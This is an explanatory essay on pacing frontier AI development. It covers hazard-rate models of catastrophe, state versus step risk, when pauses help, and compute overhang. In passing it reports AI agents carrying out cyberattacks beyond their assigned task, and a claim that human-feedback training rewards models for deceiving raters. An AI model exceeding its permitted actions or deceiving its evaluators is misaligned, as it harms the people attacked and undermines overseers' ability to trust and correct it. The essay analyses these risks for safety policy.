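# Buying time before dangerous AI and easing the race between its developers

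## The two goals and the terms needed to discuss them

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fear that companies will build systems capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe, above all the permanent loss of human control over AI. Two goals recur in their proposals. The first is to buy time to learn how to make such systems safe, either by delaying their arrival or by lengthening the last stages of their development. The second is to ease the race between developers, so that no company or country feels forced to move faster or less carefully than it thinks wise. Both goals assume that people can reduce the danger. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

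Either goal can be advanced without the other. Suppose two companies, three months apart, are both on course to build a dangerous system in 2030. If a chip shortage delays both by a year, researchers gain twelve months to study weaker models, but the companies are still three months apart, and the leader still has a reason to skip a four-month round of tests. Suppose instead that nothing delays them, but both have signed an enforceable agreement on safeguards. Then neither loses customers by running safety monitoring that makes its product slower and more expensive. Researchers get no extra time to learn about safety, but the companies apply more of what they already know.

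The agreement in the second version lowers competitive pressure. Competitive pressure is the expected loss to a developer or country from moving more slowly or carefully than its rivals. Progress on one goal often helps with the other, since a developer with no rival close behind has less to lose by waiting. But the goals can also conflict, because a delay that affects only the leader lets the others catch up.

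### Danger that adds up

Anyone who wants to say how much a delay helps needs a way to count danger. Economists who model environmental disasters use a hazard rate, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of an AI company under regulation, applies the same tool to AI. The hazard in a given month is the chance that the catastrophe strikes during that month, provided that the world has escaped it until then. The condition is there because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once, so the danger in December counts only if the world got through November. Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is

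P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent, slightly below the 12 percent obtained by adding the monthly hazards.

The correction hardly matters when the numbers are small, but in this debate they are often large. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes a worked example in which full-speed development brings a 75 percent chance of AI takeover over a year and a half. That probability corresponds to H = 1.386, or an average hazard of about 7.7 percent a month. Halving the hazard in every month lowers the probability to 50 percent, a second halving lowers it to 29 percent, and a third to 16 percent. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent as an example, not a measurement, and Gan's model uses it as an input, so every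 result derived from it is also an illustration.

Hazards also add across developers. The same proposals include a legal limit on danger, and the AI Futures Project gives the example of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If three companies each operate exactly at that limit for eighteen months, H reaches 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe is about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project concedes that the limit is in one sense enormously high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's rule, which allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

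### State hazard and step hazard

Whether a slower pace lowers the cumulative hazard depends on where the hazard comes from. Most writers now use the distinction between state risks and step risks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although a few mentions of it are older, according to *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A state risk grows with the time that people spend in a vulnerable condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from the passage to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates both with a heart patient, for whom each day without surgery adds a small risk of death, while the operation carries a much larger risk all at once.

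In this original use, the step is the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the state risks are the other threats to humanity in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a later arrival can reduce the step risk because people have more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. During the wait, however, the risk from natural and man-made dangers keeps accumulating, and other new technologies may bring step risks of their own.

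Gan applies the distinction within AI development, where it is needed to discuss pace. State hazard, in this narrower sense, is the danger added by each month that a model of a given capability exists and people use it, because longer use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger added by each advance in capability, however long the advance takes, as when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

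A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that the state hazard is 2 percent a month, all the steps together contribute 0.60 to H, and development takes eighteen months at full speed.

| Pace | State part of H | Step part of H | Total H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 62% |
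| Half speed, 36 months, nothing learned | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 73% |
| Half speed, 36 months, research halves both hazards | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 48% |

By this accounting, slowing down makes catastrophe more likely if nothing else changes. The benefit has to come from what people do with the added months, and in the example their work must cut the hazards by more than 27 percent for the slowdown to reduce the overall risk. A pause adds no step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use still add state hazard. At the same 2 percent a month, a six-month pause would add 0.12 to H.

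A hurried step seems more dangerous than a careful one, and Gan's model allows for this indirectly through safety knowledge, the stock of methods for aligning, understanding and testing models. Safety knowledge scales down the hazard of every later model, so a company that moves more slowly takes each step with more of it, provided that it spent the extra time on safety research. The results depend on how much protection a month of such research produces, and Gan says explicitly that nobody has measured this.

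### Compute, takeoff and the risk period

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given moment. Companies push it forward mainly with compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. They can use the same chips to serve customers, make models more capable or make them safer. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed devotes 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capabilities and 5 percent to safety. Total compute in the scenario doubles every six months, about as fast as the compute used in training has grown since the early 2010s. A company's compute can keep growing while it slows its research, and the chips that accumulate can make progress faster once the slowdown ends. This effect is called compute overhang.

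Compute is one reason progress might speed up. The other is that AI models can do AI research, much of which is software engineering, so a better model shortens the work on its successor. The AI Futures Project defines a takeoff period that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that takeoff would last a year and a half at full speed. Gan assumes that research runs ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, for the same amount of compute. Capability would then grow far more in a month late in takeoff than in a month early on.

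The risk period is the time when AI systems are capable enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe and protection against it is not yet adequate. A year's delay during the risk period adds state hazard from AI, but a year's delay before it does not, because no model capable of the catastrophe exists yet. Crunch time is the last stretch before developers deploy the critical systems, when powerful models exist and people can see the strategic situation more clearly than they could earlier.

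Pacing means deliberately keeping frontier AI capability from growing as fast as it could. A pause is the special case in which capability doesn't grow at all. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as one option for pacing, but Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), does not count a halt to training as pacing.

How much pacing a developer can do depends on its lead, which is the number of months since it reached the capability that its closest rival has now. Catch-up time is the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. It can be longer than the lead because a rival with less compute makes the same progress more slowly. The rival also loses some of its help when the leader stops, because it often learns from the leader's newest models, by stealing them or by distillation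 (training its own model on their outputs). For countries, Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates, which are also judgments, of a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year.

### How the two goals entered the debate

Bostrom's book gave people the vocabulary for discussing when superintelligence should arrive, but for years few of those who worried about AI tried to change when it would. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued for "buying time" as a line of work in its own right. They wanted about 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers to work on it, and thought about 20 percent already did. They listed a calmer race between developers as a side benefit, because they thought most of the value came from the time itself. They also admitted that some of the measures, such as slowing the leading company, don't calm the race.

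In December of the same year, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked why people who expected AI to threaten human survival had mostly dismissed the idea of building it more slowly. She used "slowing down" broadly, to cover slower progress in general, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers had strong grounds to think them safe. A prominent objection among those she collected was that advocates of caution would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so others would win the race. Grace did not think this objection settled the matter. She pointed out that countries have largely left human cloning and the genetic modification of people alone, without any explicit agreement and despite the advantage that such technologies might bring.

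By 2023, discussions of buying time had turned to more specific questions, such as which months are worth gaining and whether a given measure slows careful developers more than careless ones. The race between developers had its own literature, and Gan cites formal models from 2016 onward in which developers react to each other's choices.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, covers both goals. One version has 1,171 signatories, while IFP, a Washington think tank, counts over 1,300. The signatories wanted society to have the option to "buy time", and they said competitive pressure was why no company or country would slow down alone. They made the request because, they wrote, the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

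Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing very fast since roughly the summer, and that companies must slow the growth of its capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express, his reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months.

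These statements are weaker evidence than a measured trend would be. The people who made them see unreleased systems, but they also work for the competitors in the race they describe. The statements do show the timescale now under discussion. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is about as long as the whole takeoff would last at full speed if the AI Futures Project's estimate of eighteen months is roughly right.

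## How extra time lowers the risk

An extra year or two lowers the risk only through the work people do in that time. Some of that work takes months no matter how many people join in. Other work mostly needs staff or chips, which a company could supply without slowing down, so it is a weaker reason for delay.

### What the time is for

Advocates most often mention technical safety research as a use for the extra time. It covers alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers often have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so adding a second team can't speed up the work much. Larsen and colleagues call this serial research and note that some people consider it the field's bottleneck.

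The argument for delay depends partly on how far compute can replace time, which is an open question. Gan assumes that half of a company's ordinary learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. A company that raised this share from 5 to 10 percent would learn 21 percent faster. If it raised the share from 5 to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Under those assumptions, compute is a poor substitute for time. But if learning grew in proportion to compute, the same twentyfold increase would let the company do a year's learning in about eighteen days, and the argument for delay would be much weaker.

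Extra compute for safety research lowers the risk even when its returns are weak. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same model to examine a company that moves chips from customer services to safety research early on, without reducing capability research. In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and no new capability is delayed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

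Testing takes both computing power and time. A company with enough compute can run a model through thousands of automated tasks in days, but observing a year of real use takes a year. Test results can also lead a company to delay deployment. Larsen and colleagues thought it would be especially valuable if an evaluation revealed misaligned behaviour just before a company deployed a very powerful model, and the company then slowed down and warned the others.

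Extra time also helps developers use safety methods that already exist. A safer method may need more compute or more human checking, a burden known in the field as the alignment tax. For a company with a fixed number of chips, this adds months to development. Larsen and colleagues doubted in 2022 that companies would accept that burden. They considered a published list of safety techniques and gave each only about a 20 percent chance of being used if OpenAI or DeepMind built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) within a few years. More research would not solve this problem. Companies need spare time to use the techniques, which they can get from a delay or from rivals taking on the same burden.

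Institutions are slow to build. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who writes in a personal capacity, argues in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that restraint should work as a series of checkpoints, with developers having to meet a safety standard at each level of capability before moving on. He contrasts this with a single pause in which researchers make a great deal of progress, after which the race resumes as before. He also thinks it reasonable to bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party has certified that it meets the standard. People have to write these standards, pass the laws and train the assessors, and money speeds this up only a little.

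Extra time can help society deploy defences against misuse. Skilled people or AI systems may design a vaccine or software patch quickly, but factories, hospitals and system administrators take longer to put it in place. However, Carlsmith warns that the danger of a biological catastrophe may grow during a slowdown, as AI spreads the relevant skills faster than defences improve.

AI systems could do much of this work. Carlsmith expects them to help less with the political parts, which depend on decisions by people and institutions. He also notes that even if AIs do all the alignment research, it still matters how long they have to do it. AI labour would therefore speed up some of the work, but the rest would still take time.

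### A model of safety knowledge

The model by the economist Li Gan puts numbers on the research part. It leaves out institutions and outside defences, and follows one company through the takeoff period. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at its end. The company's safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows with research:

monthly growth of S = σ × y

The yield, σ, is the knowledge that a month of research adds when the company spends its usual 5 percent of compute on safety. Gan sets it at 0.086. The multiplier y equals 1 at 5 percent and rises or falls with the share, up to a maximum of 2.7.

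Knowledge and capability together determine the hazard in each month:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is measured per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly figure. Both rise steeply with capability. The last factor, e^(−S), represents the protection from safety knowledge and reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard, which takes eight months at the usual rate of research.

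At full speed the hazards add up to H = ln 4, or 1.386, which gives the 75 percent probability of catastrophe. That figure already includes eighteen months of ordinary safety research. Without it, the final model's hazard would be 5.6 a month instead of 1.2. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At a constant 1.2 a month, catastrophe has about a 70 percent chance of striking within the month.)

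Suppose the company stops at F = 0 for a year, keeps researching safety at the usual rate, and then develops as it would have without the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on treaties, summarizes the result. Twelve months of research at 0.086 per month add about 1.03 to S. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later hazard is 36 percent of what it would have been. H falls from 1.386 to 0.493, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 39 percent.

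The pause adds some hazard because the company's existing models stay in use. In the scenario, the first models have a state hazard of about 0.2 percent a month, so the pause adds only 0.018 to H. This brings H to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

Gan's example illustrates how extra time could lower the risk, but it can't show by how much, because Gan started with the 35-point drop and worked backwards. The AI Futures Project had judged that government limits on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would lower the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represented those limits as a one-year pause during which compute stands still, which is a further assumption, and then solved for the yield that gives 40 percent. The result was 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the AI Futures Project had judged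 that the limits would lower the probability only to 60 percent, the same procedure would have given 3.6 percent a month.

The formula shows how much the risk depends on how productive research is during a pause. The table below varies that productivity for a one-year pause at the start, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent and including the hazard of the pause itself.

| Productivity relative to Gan's fit | Knowledge added in a year | Later hazard shrinks to | Probability of catastrophe |
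|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.26 | 77% | 67% |
| Half | 0.52 | 60% | 57% |
| As fitted | 1.03 | 36% | 40% |
| Double | 2.07 | 13% | 17% |

The benefit of extra time also depends on the starting risk. Gan mentions lower estimates, including Samotsvety Forecasting's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk, a year of research at the fitted yield would lower it to about 10 percent. The proportional cut in hazard is the same, but the risk falls by 15 percentage points instead of 35.

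### When delay does not help

A pause buys knowledge at the price of exposure, and Gan derives a test for whether the purchase is worthwhile. Let m be the knowledge gained in a month of pause, A the cumulative hazard still to come, and w the monthly hazard of the models in use while development stands still. If the company later develops just as it would have done, a short pause lowers the risk only when

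m × A > w

At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so m has to exceed 0.0017, about 2 percent of the fitted yield. An early pause would therefore lower the risk even if safety research yielded far less than the fitted value, provided that the first models are as safe as assumed. If the state hazard were 2 percent a month and the hazard ahead were unchanged, research would need about 17 percent of the fitted yield to keep a pause from raising the risk. Near the end of takeoff, a pause would raise the risk even at the fitted yield, because the models in use are already dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

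If safety research yields nothing, a slower pace just prolongs exposure to the risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety. In Gan's version, capability research keeps 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50, and takeoff lasts thirty months instead of eighteen. If safety research is useless, these changes raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

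A complete stop can have the opposite effect. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a company that waits a year at the start then passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster and spends fewer months at each. Gan finds that this lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even when nobody learns anything. But Gan assumes that a unit of progress is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could add risk, as people who worry about compute overhang expect.

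Delay also fails to lower the risk when safety research slows as much as capability research. Suppose a chip shortage halves the speed of both. The company then reaches each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as before, but stays there twice as long. State hazard accounts for half of the full-speed scenario's H of 1.386, so doubling it raises H to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe to 87.5 percent.

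Some safety research may well slow in this way, because it needs advanced models to work on. Larsen and colleagues themselves distinguished a general slowdown of the field from a delay when AGI is close. Both give researchers more time, but only a delay when AGI is close also gives them AI assistants and a clear view of the designs that companies will use.

Finally, people may not use the extra time for safety research. A company that spends Gan's one-year pause serving customers, with no compute for safety, is still assumed to learn at half the usual rate, and the risk falls only to about 57 percent. If it moves the compute from capability research into safety research, it learns about twice as fast as usual and the risk falls to 15 percent. Without the assumption that half of ordinary learning continues even with no safety compute, the first company would end up with slightly more risk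 than at full speed.

### The 2022 argument for buying time

Gan asks what a company should do with its compute. Larsen and colleagues had earlier asked what individual researchers should do with their careers. Their main argument was that someone who delays AGI by a year gives the whole field another year to work on safety, while one more researcher adds only one person's output.

Suppose that N researchers each do r units of safety work a year. A person who spends a year on research adds r units, while a person who spends the year delaying AGI by D years adds N × r × D. The two are equal when D = 1/N. If the field has 300 researchers, which was one estimate at the time, the break-even delay is 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days.

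Larsen and colleagues thought people could do better than that. They roughly calculated that an hour of a researcher's time spent on buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. With 300 equally good researchers, each person working on buying time would have to delay AGI by roughly two to six days per year of effort to achieve this. They were already revising the calculation when they published it.

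Researchers are not equally good, though, which strengthens the argument for most of them to switch to buying time. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. If ten of the 300 are each worth 100 ordinary ones, the field does the work of 1,290 ordinary researchers, and an ordinary researcher breaks even by delaying AGI for about seven hours. One of the top ten would have to delay it by 28 days. Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted the most promising people to stay in research and others to move to buying time.

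One critic, however, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people work on advancing AI capabilities, a hundred times the number of alignment researchers. If each contributes equally, one person's work over a year makes AGI arrive about 17 minutes sooner. To reach the break-even of 1.2 days, someone trying to buy time must be a hundred times as effective at delaying AGI as the average capabilities worker is at hastening it.

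That is more plausible than it sounds, because one decision to delay AGI can offset the work of many capabilities researchers. A company's leadership can stop a training run that hundreds of people are working on, and a publication policy covers everyone at the company. The audits and evaluations that Larsen and colleagues favoured would work through decisions of this kind. But most of the benefit then depends on reaching a few decision-makers, and a large number of new advocates may not help with that. Although the calculation sets a low bar, it gives no reason to think that a typical person can clear it.

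Badly done efforts to buy time could also bring AGI closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Larsen and colleagues published their argument, replied that the world would get a lot worse if more people followed their advice. In his view, telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them want a part in building it. He said talented people had joined AI companies to gain influence, and the main effect had been faster progress. He also feared that a movement organised around political goals would be tempted to exaggerate and would lose its ability to think clearly. Habryka considered buying time one of the best uses of his own career, but he doubted that thousands of people could do it well.

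Larsen and colleagues agreed that many of the efforts they proposed were seriously risky and would work only if done extremely well. This weakens the multiplier argument a good deal, because an effort that accidentally hastens AGI by a week takes a week of work from all 300 people whom a delay would have helped. The argument therefore supports a few well-placed, competent efforts much better than it supports moving half the field into such work.

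### How productive safety research is

Both arguments assume that an extra year of research meaningfully reduces the danger. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the reduction is so hard to observe. The yield in Gan's model is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened and would be caused by models that don't exist yet. Researchers can count papers and hours and record how often a model misbehaves in a test, but someone still has to judge how much a better test result today lowers that chance. Gan reports no measurement of this.

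The amount spent on safety research doesn't show how much the research reduces the risk. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company could meet either target with research that protects nobody.

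People in the field also disagree about which work counts as safety research. In the comments on Larsen and colleagues' article, Habryka criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He argued that it directly rewards a model for deceiving the people who rate it. Another commenter replied that it also rewards useful behaviour, and that careful checking can reduce the incentive to deceive. But the same commenter thought that much of the work in this area did harm because it mostly advanced capabilities. If they were right, some research presented as safety work could raise the risk.

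The best reason to expect extra time to yield more now is that AI systems can do part of the research. In 2022 Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth five to ten times as much as a year without them. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that current models had already made safety research far more productive than it was a few years earlier. Gan accepts this as grounds for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on. Carlsmith also puts much of his hope in automated alignment research because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he adds that the AIs doing the work would have to be safe enough to use. These are all expectations of well-informed people, two of whom work at Anthropic, rather than measurements.

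AI help would not automatically improve the odds, because capability researchers get it too. Gan's main scenario makes the pessimistic assumption that research speeds up tenfold during takeoff only for capabilities, while the yield of safety research stays constant. A company at full speed therefore learns less and less about safety for each step in capability. If AI sped up both kinds of research equally, the company's safety research would fall less far behind when it went fast.

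Productive research can still fail to protect anyone if its results don't carry over to stronger models. Gan estimates that a year's pause at the start, with the freed compute moved to safety, leaves a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15 if half of the knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period. According to Carlsmith, people who expect little from alignment research on anything like current AI sometimes propose using the time to enhance human abilities, so that more capable people can take up the problem later. Carlsmith disagrees and thinks any workable restraint should leave room for research on real AI systems, partly because he doubts that governments could keep a ban in place for decades.

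Because so little is known, the most useful results are ones that hold under many assumptions. Gan tries ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in factors such as how productive research is, how well its results last and whether it also advances capabilities. In all ten, a one-year pause that moves compute into safety research near the start lowers the probability of catastrophe, by 21 to 68 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their AI research with older models also delays progress, but mostly late in takeoff, and its effect on the probability ranges from a 36-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

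## Whether time is worth more early or late

Gan's results favour delay early in takeoff over delay near its end. Many people who want to slow AI down think the months just before the critical systems appear are the most valuable. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Gan's earliest month is already late by most people's standards.

### The case for late time

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI: Crunch time* (2023) gives several reasons why time should be worth more late than early. Models are more powerful by then, so researchers can learn more from studying them and get more help from them. People also have a better idea of what the critical systems will look like, so they can better choose which safety problems to work on. Governments and companies are more aware of the danger, and some are trying to act. Finally, a developer can apply costly safeguards to a critical model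 only once it has that model.

Stein-Perlman thinks the size of the difference between early and late time is unclear and depends on the goal. Some changes make later time less valuable. More people are trying to influence AI by then, and the world may be changing so fast that it is harder to understand. Many of the advantages of later time also depend on whether people realise that dangerous AI is near.

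If late time is worth more, people trying to buy time should care which months they gain. Larsen and colleagues accepted that the last stretch was more valuable, but they still measured success in time of any kind. One reader replied that they should aim for "end time" instead. The reader argued that slowing AI progress today would mostly add months before the critical period, and could even shorten that period if careful companies gave up their leads to do it. Standards, regulation and agreements that restrain the race near the end would add the more valuable late months.

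Bostrom reaches a similar recommendation through different reasoning. For many settings of his model, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers get access to the real system. It would stay fast for about a year, then slow down as they ran out of tractable problems.

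However, this model weighs the risk against what people alive today lose by waiting. Bostrom had also planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but he left that for future work. His advice to hurry through the early years partly reflects the losses from waiting, so it is weak evidence about which months reduce the risk most.

### The case for early time

Safety knowledge can carry over to later models, so a method researchers find in the first month of takeoff can make all of those models safer, while one they find in the last month protects almost nothing before takeoff ends.

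The late period may also be very short. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability rises slowly for about a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those three months. A government could hardly write a licensing law and hire and train inspectors in that time, so it needs to have done so beforehand to use the late months well. Companies also need to form habits beforehand, such as delaying a release when a test goes badly.

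Waiting is also worth more early on. By Gan's test for short pauses, a month of waiting at the start of takeoff removes 0.117 of the total cumulative hazard of 1.386 if safety research continues at its usual rate. The reduction shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and after month 15.9 waiting increases the hazard. If the company moves its compute from capabilities to safety research during the pause, a month of waiting at the start removes 0.255, and waiting continues to reduce the hazard until month 16.7.

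These figures probably understate what a late pause could do. Gan assumes the company keeps its current model in service during the pause, so customers keep using a system that is already dangerous. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, when the exposure should be smaller. A company that stopped at month 17 and withdrew its newest model might therefore lower the risk, even though a pause at that point is harmful in Gan's calculation.

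### Comparing start dates

Gan compares the two cases by inserting a twelve-month pause at different points in takeoff. During the pause, the company moves its capability compute into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, one year late.

The cases differ in two assumptions. The research yield either stays constant over takeoff or triples because stronger models make research more productive. Knowledge either keeps its full value or loses half of it between the first model and the last. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every case.

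| Research yield by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

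Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, it lowers the risk by about 3 points, from 30 percent to 27. Whether knowledge carries over to stronger models matters far more than the start date, since losing half of it raises the risk by about 15 points.

The best start, month 9.2, is also fairly early in terms of capability, which rises slowly at first. By Gan's equations, the company has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range by then. Research yields about 22 percent more than at the start, and its results have a little less time to fade. Waiting leaves the company without extra protection for nine months, but in the main scenario those months contain only about 6 percent of the full-speed hazard. Because both the gain and the loss from waiting are small, the start date makes little difference.

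A slower takeoff makes waiting more attractive. If takeoff lasts thirty-six months at full speed and both changes apply, the best start is month 26.1, which gains 6.2 points over starting at once. If all knowledge carries over, starting at once is still best. Assuming that the yield only triples may also be too cautious for someone who expects, as Bostrom does, a burst of progress once the real system exists. These numbers all depend on the same judgments as the rest of the scenario.

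A legal limit on the monthly hazard can force a company to start its pause at a worse time. Suppose both changes apply, takeoff lasts eighteen months, and the law caps the hazard at 0.15 a month. A twelve-month pause that starts before month 13.5 doesn't leave enough lasting knowledge to keep the final models under the cap. If the pause starts after month 15.8, the company breaks the cap before pausing. The best lawful start is month 13.5, which lowers the risk by 43.2 points, slightly less than starting at once would.

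In all these comparisons, "at once" means the moment when AI fully automates software engineering. By then researchers have powerful models to study and work with, and the danger is much easier to see than it was years earlier. This is already crunch time in Stein-Perlman's sense, so Gan's result supports acting early within crunch time but isn't direct evidence about slowing AI down years before it.

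Gan's test for short pauses can also be used to estimate roughly what a month of delay before takeoff is worth. All the hazard is still ahead then, and waiting adds almost none, so the month's value depends on how much useful research people do in it. If AI assistants make research five to ten times as valuable, as Larsen and colleagues thought plausible, a month of delay before such assistants exist is worth only a fifth to a tenth as much as a month at the start of takeoff. Researchers already have some AI help, so a month now would be worth something between the two. On these assumptions, the advocates of late time are right to prefer crunch time to the years before it, and the best time to stop for research is near the start of crunch time.

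This calculation leaves out the time institutions need. It also assumes that people can tell when takeoff has begun. If they are likely to notice only halfway through, rules already in force by then become more valuable.

### How chips accumulate during a pause

So far we have assumed that the company keeps to its old schedule after the pause, but it could go faster. In Gan's scenario, its compute quadruples during a year-long pause. If it then puts its usual half into capability research, that research has four times the compute it would have had at the same stage without the pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The faster research makes up much of the lost time, so a twelve-month pause at the start delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

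This effect, called compute overhang, shortens the last stage of development. By Gan's equations, the company would take about 2.1 months to get through the upper half of the capability range after such a pause, compared with 2.9 months at full speed. It would have an extra year with its weakest models but over three weeks less with its most dangerous ones.

It could avoid this by using fewer of its chips for capability research. Once compute has quadrupled over a year, one eighth of it equals half of what was available a year earlier. A company that gives capability research one eighth can therefore reach every milestone exactly twelve months later than originally scheduled. The other seven eighths are available for customers and safety research.

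In Gan's results, the risk after an early pause depends on how the company resumes. A company that pauses for a year near the start, moves its capability compute into safety research, and then resumes with half its compute on capability has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If it instead follows its old schedule a year late, the risk is 15 percent. The old schedule is slower, so the company spends longer with each dangerous model, but it also has more time to learn before it builds the next one.

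The company could go further by putting all its compute into safety during the pause, and afterward all the compute the replay doesn't need. In the model, this lowers the risk to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for thirty months. In a milder version, the company works only on safety for 7.5 months, then uses 21 percent of its compute for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. The risk is then 8 percent.

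All of this depends on the company keeping to the plan. Gan assumes it does, although the extra chips would let it speed up at any moment and its competitors might give it a reason to.

### How likely overhang is

Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) that limits on training compute cause rapid progress later only if the limits end suddenly or developers find a way around them, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If the limits stay in force, it doesn't matter how fast companies could move without them.

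He describes two extreme possibilities for what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress jumps back to its old curve, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause delays progress by a full year. He expects an outcome somewhere in between. Gan's scenario also falls between the two, since the company recovers 6.8 of the twelve months.

A developer is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because developers learn from each model they train. A company will do better with a very large training run if it completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and help with research, and a pause interrupts all of these. Gan's model accounts for the lost help with research, because the company resumes with the weak research models it had when it stopped. But compute in Gan's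 model keeps growing at the same rate, which would require investors to keep paying for chips.

History offers little support for the fear of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress on the record stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engines kept improving, and resumed in earnest only in 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record. Two years of very rapid gains followed, but the record did not quite get back to its earlier trend, and the gains soon stopped.

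Such cases may be rare for several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled staff may leave a field that they expect to stay restricted. A pause can also slow progress in the inputs a technology depends on. Carmakers chasing records bought almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a halt to AI development would probably slow chip development too.

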